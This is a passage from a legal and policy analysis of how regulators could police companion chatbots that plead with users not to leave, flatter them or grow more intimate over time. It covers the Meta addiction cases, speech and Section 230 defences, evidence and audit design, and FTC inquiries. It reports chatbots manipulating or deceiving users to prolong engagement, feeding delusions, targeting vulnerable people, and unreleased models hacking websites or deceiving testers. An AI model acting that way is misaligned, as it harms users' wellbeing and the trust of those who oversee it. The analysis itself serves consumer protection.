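The European Union applies a different test. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The pressure must also be likely to cause a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, such decisions can include continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, so a plea that keeps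 someone chatting might qualify even if the user pays nothing. The directive generally protects the average consumer, with a more protective standard when a practice foreseeably affects a group that is vulnerable because of age or infirmity. A regulator does not have to prove that the consumer was injured or that the harm outweighed the benefits, but would have to show that a companion chatbot has a "position of power" over its user, which is plausible after months of intimacy but much less so on the first day.

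### The Meta cases as a model

The states' suits against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, are the model for the chatbot cases. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had built infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to maximize the time children spent on its platforms, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026). Other states sued in their own courts. Several of these cases and a related private suit ended in 2026, but they decided less about addictive design than the sums involved suggest.

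| Case | Outcome | Legal basis | What it decided about engagement features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million penalty | State Unfair Practices Act | No separate finding reported |
| Los Angeles jury, March | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Negligence | The apps' design harmed a young user |
| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million for treatment and prevention | Public nuisance | The features prolonged use and contributed to mental illness |
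| States' federal trial, August | Settlement of up to $18 billion | Consumer protection and children's privacy | Nothing |
| Second New Mexico case, October | $25 billion judgment | Deception about privacy and content moderation | Nothing |

New Mexico's first case is the most informative. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that the penalty was for misrepresenting the platforms' safety and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. Because the verdict covered both false statements and dangerous conditions, it is hard to know whether the jury would have penalized the design without the false statements.

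The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, made clearer findings in the second phase. He ruled that Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He also found that these features contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk. A state would want a court to make similar findings about a chatbot. But he was applying public nuisance law, which concerns harm to the community as a whole, whether or not individual consumers could have avoided it. Meta said it would appeal.

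The judge's order was narrower than his findings. New Mexico had asked for fundamental changes to addictive features (CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026)). The judge imposed limits on teenagers' use and other safety changes for five years, according to The Irish Times' *Meta ordered to pay $567 million over harm to children’s wellbeing* (2026). But he refused to make Meta change its algorithms because doing so might conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, according to *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) from The Piñon Post, a local news site citing CNBC. If that report is right, he was unwilling to change what the software shows people even though he was fully persuaded that its design caused harm.

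Meta settled with 47 states on August 26, about a week into the federal trial, after the head of Instagram had begun to testify but before a jury could decide the case. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, gave an early figure of $17 billion, and AP's *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026) later put it at up to $18 billion. Meta agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts. A settlement this large makes other companies take notice, but it doesn't establish that addictive design is unfair. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) shows that the still larger New Mexico judgment in October has nothing to do with addictive design.

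Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed two months before the public nuisance ruling, adds negligence and public nuisance to the consumer protection claims, so it includes every legal theory on which Meta has lost at trial. Florida could win on the negligence and nuisance counts without a ruling on unfairness.

The remedies don't transfer as easily. A court can cap a teenager's daily use of ChatGPT or ban notifications during school without reading any messages. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts say, but a companion chatbot's plea works through its words, so a court that forbids it has to specify which words are banned. That gives chatbot companies a better speech defense than Meta has for its infinite scroll.

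### Whether a chatbot's plea is protected speech

The main ruling on this defense so far came in a private suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In their last exchange, the chatbot allegedly urged him to come home to it.

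Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech, whether or not the speaker is human. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including one under the same Florida consumer protection statute that the attorney general now uses against OpenAI. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

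The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. It is one trial judge's preliminary view, and it left the company free to try again with a better explanation, which other judges may well find persuasive. People read a chatbot's replies for information, comfort and stories, just as they read books, and letting a government censor those replies freely would give it great power over what people learn.

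In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court rejected California's argument that games differ from books because the player takes part in the violence. It also rejected the state's psychological studies, which showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. Because the law targeted games for their content, California had to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. A law against clingy behavior by companion chatbots would probably face the same standard. The finding that a chatbot's outright plea to stay keeps adults for an extra 26 seconds would fall far short of that standard.

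*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives the companies only limited support for a free-speech defence. The Supreme Court said that a social media platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave online, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether the answer might change if a platform left its choices to AI. A chatbot that learned to plead because pleading kept people talking resembles both situations, since no one at the company meant to tell users "please don't leave me."

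A company that deliberately wrote its companion's clingy personality has a stronger claim that the plea is its own expression than a company whose training produced the same behavior by accident. Evidence of intent would therefore help a company's speech defense but hurt it when a state seeks penalties for willful violations. A company could avoid this conflict by relying on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did, because that right doesn't depend on what the company intended.

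States have some good replies to a First Amendment defence. The amendment does not protect every use of words. The servicemen who refused to reassemble a furnace made their demand in words, and nobody would call it censorship to punish them. Speech that proposes a sale gets less protection than a novel, and misleading commercial speech gets none. A companion that says "I would miss you" to someone canceling a $15 plan, as in Case C, is helping to sell the plan. Courts would probably let a state restrict such messages, particularly if the rule only required the company to process the cancellation first.

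A regulator could also restrict how a company develops its chatbot rather than what the chatbot says. A rule might forbid rewarding a model for longer sessions, or require companies to test long conversations before a release. Such rules resemble the limits on Meta's notifications, although a company could object that training a model is like editing a magazine. They suit Case B, where the assistant gradually grows more intimate, because there is no particular sentence to ban. Regulation is hardest to defend against the speech objection in Case A, because the user is an adult, no sale is in progress, and the complaint is about what the companion says.

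### How the July 2026 proposal shows the danger

Under the FTC's July 2026 proposal, a company deceives customers if it steers its chatbot's answers toward goals they don't expect. The proposal illustrates the constitutional objection about speech, because the FTC would have to decide which answers are steered and which are merely accurate. On a political question, an official could easily mistake an unwelcome answer for a biased one, and a company might change its chatbot's answers to avoid an investigation.

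A rule on emotional escalation would give officials a similar choice about tone, because they would have to decide how much affection is too much and whether a grieving widow's companion chatbot may say it missed her. The vaguer the rule, the more easily a hostile official could investigate companion chatbots for gay users and ignore similar ones for straight users, while claiming to care only about manipulation.

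But the comparison has limits, because political opinion is at the center of First Amendment protection and a ban on pleading after a goodbye doesn't favor any side of a public debate. The ban also leaves the company free to express affection at every other point in the conversation. A rule confined to goodbyes and cancellations would be much easier to defend than one against "manipulative" chatbots.

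Ferguson's record suggests the FTC could act without abandoning his view of the First Amendment. He objected to the Snap complaint partly on free speech grounds, yet the agency he chairs is willing to police what chatbots say when it can describe the problem as deception. The same approach would cover a company that promised its companion would never pressure users and then released one that did, but not a company that had made no such promise.

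### Whether Section 230 covers a company's own model

Under Section 230, a website can't be treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT tells a user that he is a genius, no other person has written that sentence, so OpenAI appears to be at least partly responsible for creating it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the law's protection. Character Technologies didn't raise Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*.

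In the FTC's case against Match Group, Section 230 barred the claims about fake romantic messages because scammers had written the messages. The defense would have been far weaker if Match had used its own language model to write them.

A chatbot company could reply that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. That argument seems too broad, since it would also cover a newspaper columnist who learns from other people's writing and answers readers' questions. It is stronger for user-made characters. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, another user had created the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide and had given it an unstable personality, but that user had not written the threat. A court might protect the company for hosting the character's description and still hold it responsible for the lines its model produced.

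The speech and Section 230 defenses are also in tension. A company that claims First Amendment protection for itself has to argue that the output is its own expression, while Section 230 requires it to argue that the output comes from somebody else. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), concluding that Section 230 does not protect a platform's recommendations if they are its own expression under *Moody*. Other courts may disagree, and a company can avoid part of the conflict by relying only on its users' right to receive speech.

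### Whether companies had fair notice

Finally, a company could argue that it had no warning that a warm chatbot might be illegal. The Constitution requires the government to give fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing someone. No statute or FTC rule specifies how a companion chatbot must respond when a user says goodnight, and the FTC staff's warnings about attachment to bots were informal posts.

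The hotel company Wyndham made this argument after hackers broke into its computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and the FTC accused it of unfairly weak security. Wyndham said the agency had never specified what security it required. The Third Circuit rejected the defense in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015). It held that Wyndham was entitled only to notice that a court could find its conduct unfair under the statute's conditions, and that the company certainly had such notice after the second break-in.

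By that reasoning, a chatbot company has notice if it has enough information to realize that its product may be causing substantial, unavoidable harm without enough benefit, even if no rule mentions goodbyes. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 could serve as notice to OpenAI, like Wyndham's first break-in. Complaints from users or warnings from employees would do the same for another company. Notice is much more doubtful for a behavior that nobody had measured when the company released its product.

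The defense is stronger in a chatbot case than it was for Wyndham, for two reasons. First, courts expect clearer rules when a law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what is legal tend to say less. Second, states that rely on the older criteria are enforcing vaguer wording than section 5(n). A developer can try to estimate whether a design does more harm than good, but it is hard to know in advance what a judge in Connecticut or Florida will consider "unscrupulous". The older wording makes Case A easier for a state to win, but it also helps the company argue that it had no fair warning.

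However, fair notice is mainly a defense against punishment. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's sanctions against two broadcasters over brief swearing and nudity because the agency had changed its policy without warning them. The Court left the agency free to enforce the new policy in the future. A chatbot company that wins on notice might escape penalties for its chatbot's past pleas but still have to prevent new ones.

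## What evidence a regulator would need

To win an unfairness case against a chatbot company, a regulator has to show what the chatbot did, what happened to users because of it, and what users would lose if the chatbot stopped doing it. Anyone can study a chatbot's behavior by talking to it, but most of the evidence about its effects on users is on the company's servers or in medical files.

The FTC has to show that each condition of the unfairness test is more likely than not met. Scientists usually set a stricter standard, by convention calling an effect significant only if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Courts don't always require statistical significance. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of a cold remedy that had allegedly cost some users their sense of smell, and the Supreme Court refused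 to hold that reports of harm matter only if they are statistically significant. A regulator can therefore combine a suggestive study with internal emails and a doctor's opinion, but it will lose if the judge thinks it equally likely that the users would have become ill anyway.

### What would prove each condition

To show substantial injury, the regulator has to prove both the harm and its cause. Hospital records can establish that someone had a psychotic episode, and bank statements can show that someone paid for an unwanted month of service. Chat logs can show that a user said goodbye at 11 p.m., received a plea to stay and kept typing until 3 a.m., but not that the user would have slept without the plea.

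Whether users could reasonably avoid the harm depends on what they knew and what they tried to do. Useful evidence would include the notices they saw when they signed up, how many found the setting that turns off the chatbot's pleas to stay, and how often they repeated that they wanted to leave. The company will point to everyone who left without difficulty, so the regulator needs figures for users who had trouble leaving.

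The best evidence on whether the pleas benefit users would be a test in which the company removed them and asked users whether they liked the app any less. A memo showing that the company rejected an inexpensive fix because it would shorten sessions would be nearly as good. Epic's worry that a confirmation screen would reduce "impulse purchases" in *Fortnite* was evidence of this kind.

| Evidence | What it could prove | Who holds it | How a company could challenge it |
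| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation logs | What the chatbot wrote, and whether the user was trying to leave | The company, and users who saved their chats | The chats are unusual, or the user asked for the drama |
| System prompts and character instructions | Whether someone told the chatbot to plead | The company, or the user who made the character | The instructions asked only for warmth |
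| Training targets | Whether the company rewarded longer use | The company | Training had many targets, and nobody can trace the pleas to this one |
| A/B tests, which give different versions to different users | Whether a feature keeps people longer | The company | The test measured time and not health |
| Retention dashboards | Who stays longest, and at what hours | The company | People stay because they enjoy it |
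| Internal warnings | What the company knew, and what a fix would have cost | The company and its former employees | One worried employee doesn't prove a danger |
| Clinical records | That an injury occurred, and when it began | Patients, doctors and hospitals | The illness came first |
| Expert testimony | Whether the behavior could have caused the injury | Experts that either side hires | The expert's method is unreliable |

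Internal warnings mostly show what a company knew, and section 5(n) doesn't require knowledge. They help more when a state seeks penalties for willful violations or when the company claims it lacked fair notice. The absence of an incriminating system prompt also proves little, because training can lead a model to produce pleading messages without any instruction to do so.

### The problem of distressed users

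People in distress may use chatbots more than others, which can make a harmless chatbot look dangerous. Suppose an app has a million users, a tenth of whom were already in distress when they signed up. Over the next year, 1 percent of the distressed users and 0.05 percent of the others enter a psychiatric hospital, and the app has no effect on either group. But 40 percent of the distressed users become heavy users, compared with 10 percent of the others.

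At these hypothetical rates, about 0.34 percent of heavy users are hospitalized, compared with 0.12 percent of light users. That is almost three times the rate, although the app caused none of the illness.

A researcher can reduce this bias by comparing people who were equally distressed at the start, but few companies will have measured their users' mental health before sign-up. The bias can also favor the company. If a chatbot makes some people so ill that they stop using it, a careless analyst will count them as light users.

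### Scripted audits

A regulator can run a scripted audit without the company's cooperation. It could follow the procedure that De Freitas and colleagues used to study goodbyes, with a few additions. Each test account should have a stated age and a history, and the regulator should save every reply with the date and app version. The people judging the replies shouldn't know which app wrote them. Some conversations should continue without a goodbye, to check whether the chatbot is equally clingy when the user isn't trying to leave.

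A regulator would need only a small sample. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of 200 goodbyes, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the behavior is very unlikely to have been rare under those test conditions.

State attorneys general have already relied on outside testing in court. The consumer groups US PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. It told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia cited the test in the company's bankruptcy case. The test is good evidence that the chatbot made a promise the company might not keep, which would help with a deception claim. It doesn't show how many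 real users received such a promise or what they did because of it.

The main bias in an audit is that the tester isn't a real user. A script may provoke behavior that few customers see, or miss behavior that appears only after months of conversation. It may also fail to reveal that a chatbot singles out vulnerable people, as Williams and Carroll's models learned to do. A regulator can answer some of these objections by taking scripts from chats that users donate, choosing characters in proportion to their popularity, and including test accounts that show signs of crisis. Even a perfect audit can't prove injury, because it measures only what the chatbot writes.

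### Comparing users before and after a change

When a company adds or removes a feature, a regulator can check whether users' behavior changed at the same time. The regulator picks an outcome in advance, such as the number of messages sent after midnight, and measures it for several weeks before and after the change. It then does the same for similar users whose access to the feature didn't change, and subtracts their change in the outcome from the first group's.

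Subtracting the change among people still using the old version can greatly alter the estimated effect of an update. In a hypothetical case, the share of users who show signs of a crisis rises from 0.15 to 0.18 percent after the update, but also rises from 0.15 to 0.17 percent among people on the old version. Two-thirds of the apparent effect would have happened anyway, perhaps because exams had started or the company had improved its detector.

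OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would be a natural candidate for such a study because the company began withdrawing it within days of its release. Company records showing that users' late-night use or delusional conversations rose and fell with the update would be good evidence of an effect. But a few days is too short to reveal a dependence that builds over months.

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, so a regulator could also compare 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who kept it. Birthdays divide the two groups more or less at random, though some of the 17-year-olds will have lied about their age or moved to another app.

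The main source of bias is that something else may change at the same time as the model. A company often updates a model, redesigns the app and runs an advertising campaign in the same month. Users can also choose when to install an update, and the first to install it may already be the heaviest users.

### Experiments with a control group

Random assignment keeps distressed users from skewing the comparison because, with enough people, each group will contain about the same proportion of them. Companies routinely run such experiments to decide which features to keep.

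A useful experiment would start with an app whose chatbot already pleads with users to stay. The company would randomly assign half of its users to receive a friendly farewell instead and leave everything else the same. It would decide beforehand which outcomes to measure, such as sleep, spending, and hospital visits that users agree to report. After some months, it would compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who had quit the app. The pleas might have driven away the users they upset, and if the company counted only those who stayed, the pleading version would look harmless. This experiment is easier to defend ethically than one that adds pleading, since it only removes a possible cause of harm.

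A company's existing experiments may be less useful. They often last only a few weeks and measure what the company wanted to know, which is more likely to be session length than users' sleep. The company also chooses which results to write up. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of every experiment on the feature, including those the company abandoned.

The number of people needed depends mostly on how rare the outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual approximation for two equal groups is:

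n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of people in each group, p₁ is the rate of the outcome without the feature, and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means the experiment would detect a real effect of that size four times out of five.

In a hypothetical case, pleading raises the rate of a serious outcome from 0.10 to 0.15 percent of users. The squared sum is 7.84, the expression in square brackets is about 0.0025, and the squared difference is 0.00000025. The experiment would therefore need about 78,000 people in each group. On average, 78 people in the group without the pleas would have the outcome, compared with 117 in the group with them, so the experiment would have to detect a difference of about 39 cases.

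Showing that people stay longer is far easier. The outright plea in the farewell experiment added about 26 seconds, and the times after that plea had a standard deviation of 91 seconds. If the standard deviation is the same in both groups, the corresponding formula for averages, n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (91 ÷ 26)², gives about 190 people per group. De Freitas and colleagues had roughly that many.

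| Effect to detect | Without the feature | With the feature | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer stay after a goodbye | 16 seconds | 42 seconds | 190 |
| Serious outcome doubles (hypothetical) | 0.10% | 0.20% | 23,500 |
| Serious outcome rises by half (hypothetical) | 0.10% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| The same rise in an outcome ten times rarer (hypothetical) | 0.010% | 0.015% | 780,000 |
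| Serious outcome rises by half, but only in the fifth of users who encounter the feature (hypothetical) | 0.10% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

The last row describes a likely problem. Many users never say goodbye, so they never receive a plea, and including them dilutes the effect. The company could instead compare only users who have said goodbye at least once, starting from their first goodbye, since the two versions of the app look identical until then. It would then need 78,000 such users in each group, which means about 390,000 users per group in total if one in five says goodbye.

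University researchers can recruit a few hundred people, which is enough to prove that a chatbot prolongs use, but they can seldom recruit 156,000 and follow them for months. OpenAI could do so with about 0.02 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. A company whose companion app has 50,000 users couldn't run a study that large, so a regulator shouldn't treat the lack of one as proof that the company hid something. A court also shouldn't accept a study of a few hundred people as proof that a chatbot is safe.

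A few injuries can be enough evidence without statistics if their cause is as obvious as it was in *International Harvester*. When it is less obvious, a regulator with only a few cases has to examine each one closely.

### Clinical review of individual cases

In a clinical review, psychiatrists or other specialists try to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular person's illness. They collect the medical records, the full chat history, and accounts from family and friends, then put everything on one timeline. At least two of them should reach a view independently before discussing the case. They look for other explanations, such as drugs, earlier episodes or a recent loss, and check whether the symptoms appeared before the chatbot's behavior changed. They also ask whether the person improved after they stopped using the chatbot, and whether the symptoms returned if they used it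 again.

In Jacob Irwin's case, reviewers would want to know how he was sleeping before ChatGPT allegedly began to praise his theory, because that could show whether the illness came first. Allan Brooks says he lost faith in his discovery after he consulted Gemini. This suggests that ChatGPT's assurances had helped sustain his belief, but he might already have been ready to doubt it.

Selection is the main bias in case evidence. Reviewers usually see people who sued, spoke to a reporter or had a family who saved the logs, but not people who had similar conversations and were fine. Hindsight makes this worse, because a chatbot's remark can seem much more ominous to someone who knows the user later died. A regulator can reduce both problems by drawing cases from hospital records instead of lawsuits, and by having some reviewers judge the chats without knowing the outcome.

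Clinical review can show that a chatbot probably harmed certain people and how, but not how often this happens. Clinical review and company data on how many users had similar conversations might together be enough to prove substantial injury without a very large experiment.

### What the FTC asked seven companies in 2025

The FTC already has the power to demand most of this evidence. In September 2025, it announced that its commissioners had voted 3–0 to issue 6(b) orders, which demand information for a study, to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Each company had 45 days to file a sworn report, and most questions covered the period since January 2022.

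Much of the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* bears directly on emotional escalation. It requires each company to explain how it makes money from engagement and which features lengthen chats or are likely to, whether or not anyone designed them for that purpose. Companies must also report the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile of users' daily minutes, by age group. The 95th percentile, which one user in 20 exceeds, would reveal heavy use that OpenAI's average for teenagers can obscure.

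The FTC also asks for the system prompts behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group. Companies must describe every safety measure they considered before and after release and explain why they rejected any of them. They must also hand over documents about concerns employees raised and all research linking the product to harm or longer use, explicitly including A/B tests. These materials would be close to ideal for proving the three conditions, but the FTC does not ask how a companion responds when a user says goodbye.

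The choice of companies is less helpful. Of the six apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, only Character.AI belongs to a company that received an order. The orders did not cover PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative replies in the audit.

The study's purpose is also narrower than its questions suggest. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* mainly discusses children. It mentions chatbots that explain how to commit violence or engage minors in obscene role-play, and it warns that children may tell a friendly chatbot private things that the company then sells. It doesn't mention adults who stay up late because a companion chatbot begs them to.

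In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025), one of the three FTC commissioners, described Adam Raine's death and wrote that chatbots "are products like any other" whose makers must obey consumer protection law. He wrote that the study had no specific law enforcement purpose, but that the FTC should not hesitate to act if later, targeted investigations showed a violation.

So the answers may help the FTC decide where to look without themselves supporting a lawsuit. DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), a law firm's guide, says the FTC doesn't use information from such a study for law enforcement, though the study can influence later cases. To sue, the agency would probably have to demand many of the same documents again in an investigation. The guide also says these studies often take years.

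By early December 2026, almost 15 months after the FTC sent the orders, no report had appeared. In June, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) described it as forthcoming. Ferguson said lawmakers need empirical evidence because the debate relies on anecdotes and a few prominent incidents. He said the study would also inform the agency's enforcement strategy, but signaled that the agency would be cautious at first.

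### The October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

A civil investigative demand is a subpoena the FTC uses to investigate a possible violation, so it can lead more directly to a lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, the agency sent one each to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the demands came out of an investigation the FTC had begun earlier in the year, which also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

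Each of the FTC's demands ran to more than 50 pages, according to an unnamed source in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. They sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

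On October 26, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

Nobody has reported that these demands cover emotional design, so they are not evidence that the FTC is preparing a case about pleading or flattery. They could still turn up tests for sycophancy in documents about safeguards, or promises in marketing materials that a chatbot later failed to meet. That evidence would fit a deception case better than an unfairness case.

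### Who controls the conversations

A regulator that wants users' chats faces a separate legal problem, because the Electronic Communications Privacy Act limits when certain communications providers may give the government their customers' messages. The 2025 orders exclude anything the act forbids companies to disclose. A chatbot company could argue that it is a provider covered by the act, and a regulator could answer that the user was talking to the company's own software. The regulator can avoid much of this dispute by asking injured users for their own chats and asking the company for statistics.

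A company may also sell the evidence a regulator would need. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and sought to sell its data on about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. The data includes chat logs and "risk scores", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. If those scores measure how vulnerable a user seemed, they could show which users the company knew were in danger.

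Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that an anonymous bidder offered $10 million and that the court ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose selling the user data. Their concern is privacy. Deleting all the chats would protect users, but it would also destroy evidence that injured people and regulators might need. A court could instead require an independent custodian to keep a sealed copy until the lawsuits end.

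### How specific an order must be

A regulator can win its case and still end up with an order too vague to enforce. In *LabMD*, the FTC had ordered the laboratory to adopt a "reasonably designed" data security program. The Eleventh Circuit held that the order was unenforceable. It reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether the program lacked a necessary measure, and the judge could not use the order to decide who was right.

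Other appeals courts don't have to follow that decision. But a company that loses before the FTC can appeal in any circuit where it does business or used the practice, so a national chatbot company could usually choose the Eleventh Circuit.

An order requiring "reasonable safeguards against emotional manipulation" would probably fail for the same reason. So would an order to reduce "negative impacts", which the 2025 study defines as any actual or potential adverse effect of a chatbot's outputs, use or design. That definition works well for collecting information, but a company couldn't tell from it what to stop doing. The study's definition of "output" is a better model. It includes messages that the chatbot sends outside the app to bring a user back, so an order that used it to ban pleading would cover text messages as well as the chat window.

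The following terms are hypothetical, and each is written for one of the three example chatbots:

| Chatbot | Sample order term | How the FTC could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case A, which pleads at every goodbye | After an adult says goodbye, the companion may send one farewell. It may not ask the user to stay, ask why the user is leaving or say that it will suffer. Adults may turn this limit off for role-play. | An outside auditor sends 1,000 goodbyes each quarter, from a list that the FTC approves |
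| Case B, which grows more intimate over weeks | The company may not reward the model in training for longer sessions or more frequent visits. Before each major update, it must run 500 simulated conversations of at least 300 messages and count how often the assistant claims to love the user or discourages contact with family. | The company keeps its training records and gives the FTC the test results before release |
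| Case C, which pleads when the user cancels a paid plan | The companion's first reply to a cancellation request must contain a working cancel button. It may not express sadness or ask the user to reconsider before the user has canceled. | Test accounts try to cancel by every available method |

The term for Case A also needs to allow some failures, because a language model will occasionally break almost any rule, and a single plea could otherwise expose the company to a penalty. Suppose the order allows up to ten failures in 1,000 test goodbyes. A company whose companion pleads in 0.5 percent of goodbyes would pass about 99 percent of the audits, while one whose companion pleads in 2 percent would fail about 99 percent.

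Case B is the hardest to put into an order. A ban on rewarding longer sessions is clear, but a model could still become clingy under it because users give clingy replies a thumbs-up. The testing requirement is clear too, though the FTC would still have to say which results are bad enough to block a release. It could forbid a new version from scoring significantly worse than the previous one, but if the previous version was already too intimate, the company could comply without making the assistant safer.

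## Whether complaint databases work as safety signals

A regulator can't demand every chatbot company's records at once, so it needs a way to choose which product to investigate. Complaints from the public are the easiest guide to obtain. They can provide a safety signal, which is a pattern in reports that suggests a product may cause a harm. A signal justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the product causes the harm. The FTC already holds complaints from people who say a chatbot drove them or a relative into a crisis, but it keeps them in a database used mainly to catch scammers.

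### How Consumer Sentinel works

The database, Consumer Sentinel, stores reports that people make to the FTC by phone or online. According to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to a congressional committee, nearly 180 other sources also contribute, including state attorneys general. Thousands of law enforcement officials can search the reports.

The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) counts 6.5 million reports for that year and sorts them into 29 main categories. The largest are credit bureaus, identity theft and imposter scams. Funeral services have their own category, with 1,233 reports, but chatbots and psychological harm do not. People choose how much detail to include in their reports. The FTC doesn't verify the reports, and it deletes them after five years.

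The FTC doesn't intervene in individual disputes. Its spokesperson Juliana Henderson said it uses complaints "to help target our investigatory resources", according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. She did not say whether the FTC was using them to investigate any AI service. CBS News reported that the subpoenas the FTC sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 followed safety incidents, so they don't show that complaints about chatbots have led to an investigation.

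The system works fairly well for fraud. The FTC told Congress that many of its fraud cases begin with Sentinel reports or rely on them. In early 2025 the reports also showed a rise in text messages demanding payment of fake road tolls, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025). People who paid a fake toll know what happened and how much they lost, and many others received much the same text, whereas a person who has grown dependent on a chatbot may not know that anything is wrong.

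### What people told the FTC about chatbots

*WIRED* asked the FTC for complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and received 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary problems, such as canceling a subscription. But at least seven people said ChatGPT had caused severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises, according to *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*, a summary of *WIRED*'s findings. One complaint mentioned "highly convincing emotional language".

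A separate request produced 93 complaints about ChatGPT covering about a year, and Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reprints eight of them. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. A Virginia user in their sixties reported staying awake for more than 24 hours because ChatGPT had convinced them that someone planned to kill them.

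The Florida complaint in Gizmodo's set is the closest to Case B, the assistant that grows more intimate over several weeks. A user in their thirties wrote that ChatGPT had "simulated deep emotional intimacy, spiritual mentorship, and therapeutic engagement" over time. The user became distressed after realizing that ChatGPT had no feelings for them. They reported confusion and emotional harm but no hospital stay or lost money, so the FTC would have trouble calling this a substantial injury.

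FedScoop obtained a third set of complaints, which covers OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic. It has about 196 entries, 14 of which the FTC withheld. The table sorts the other 182 by main subject. An entry counts as psychological harm if its main complaint is that a chatbot's replies, its handling of distress or its withdrawal caused someone distress, fear, dependence or illness.

| Main subject | Entries (approximate) | Share of readable entries |
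| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing, usage limits, account access or service | 73 | 40% |
| Scams by outsiders, such as fake xAI cryptocurrency | 27 | 15% |
| Psychological harm | 16 | 9% |
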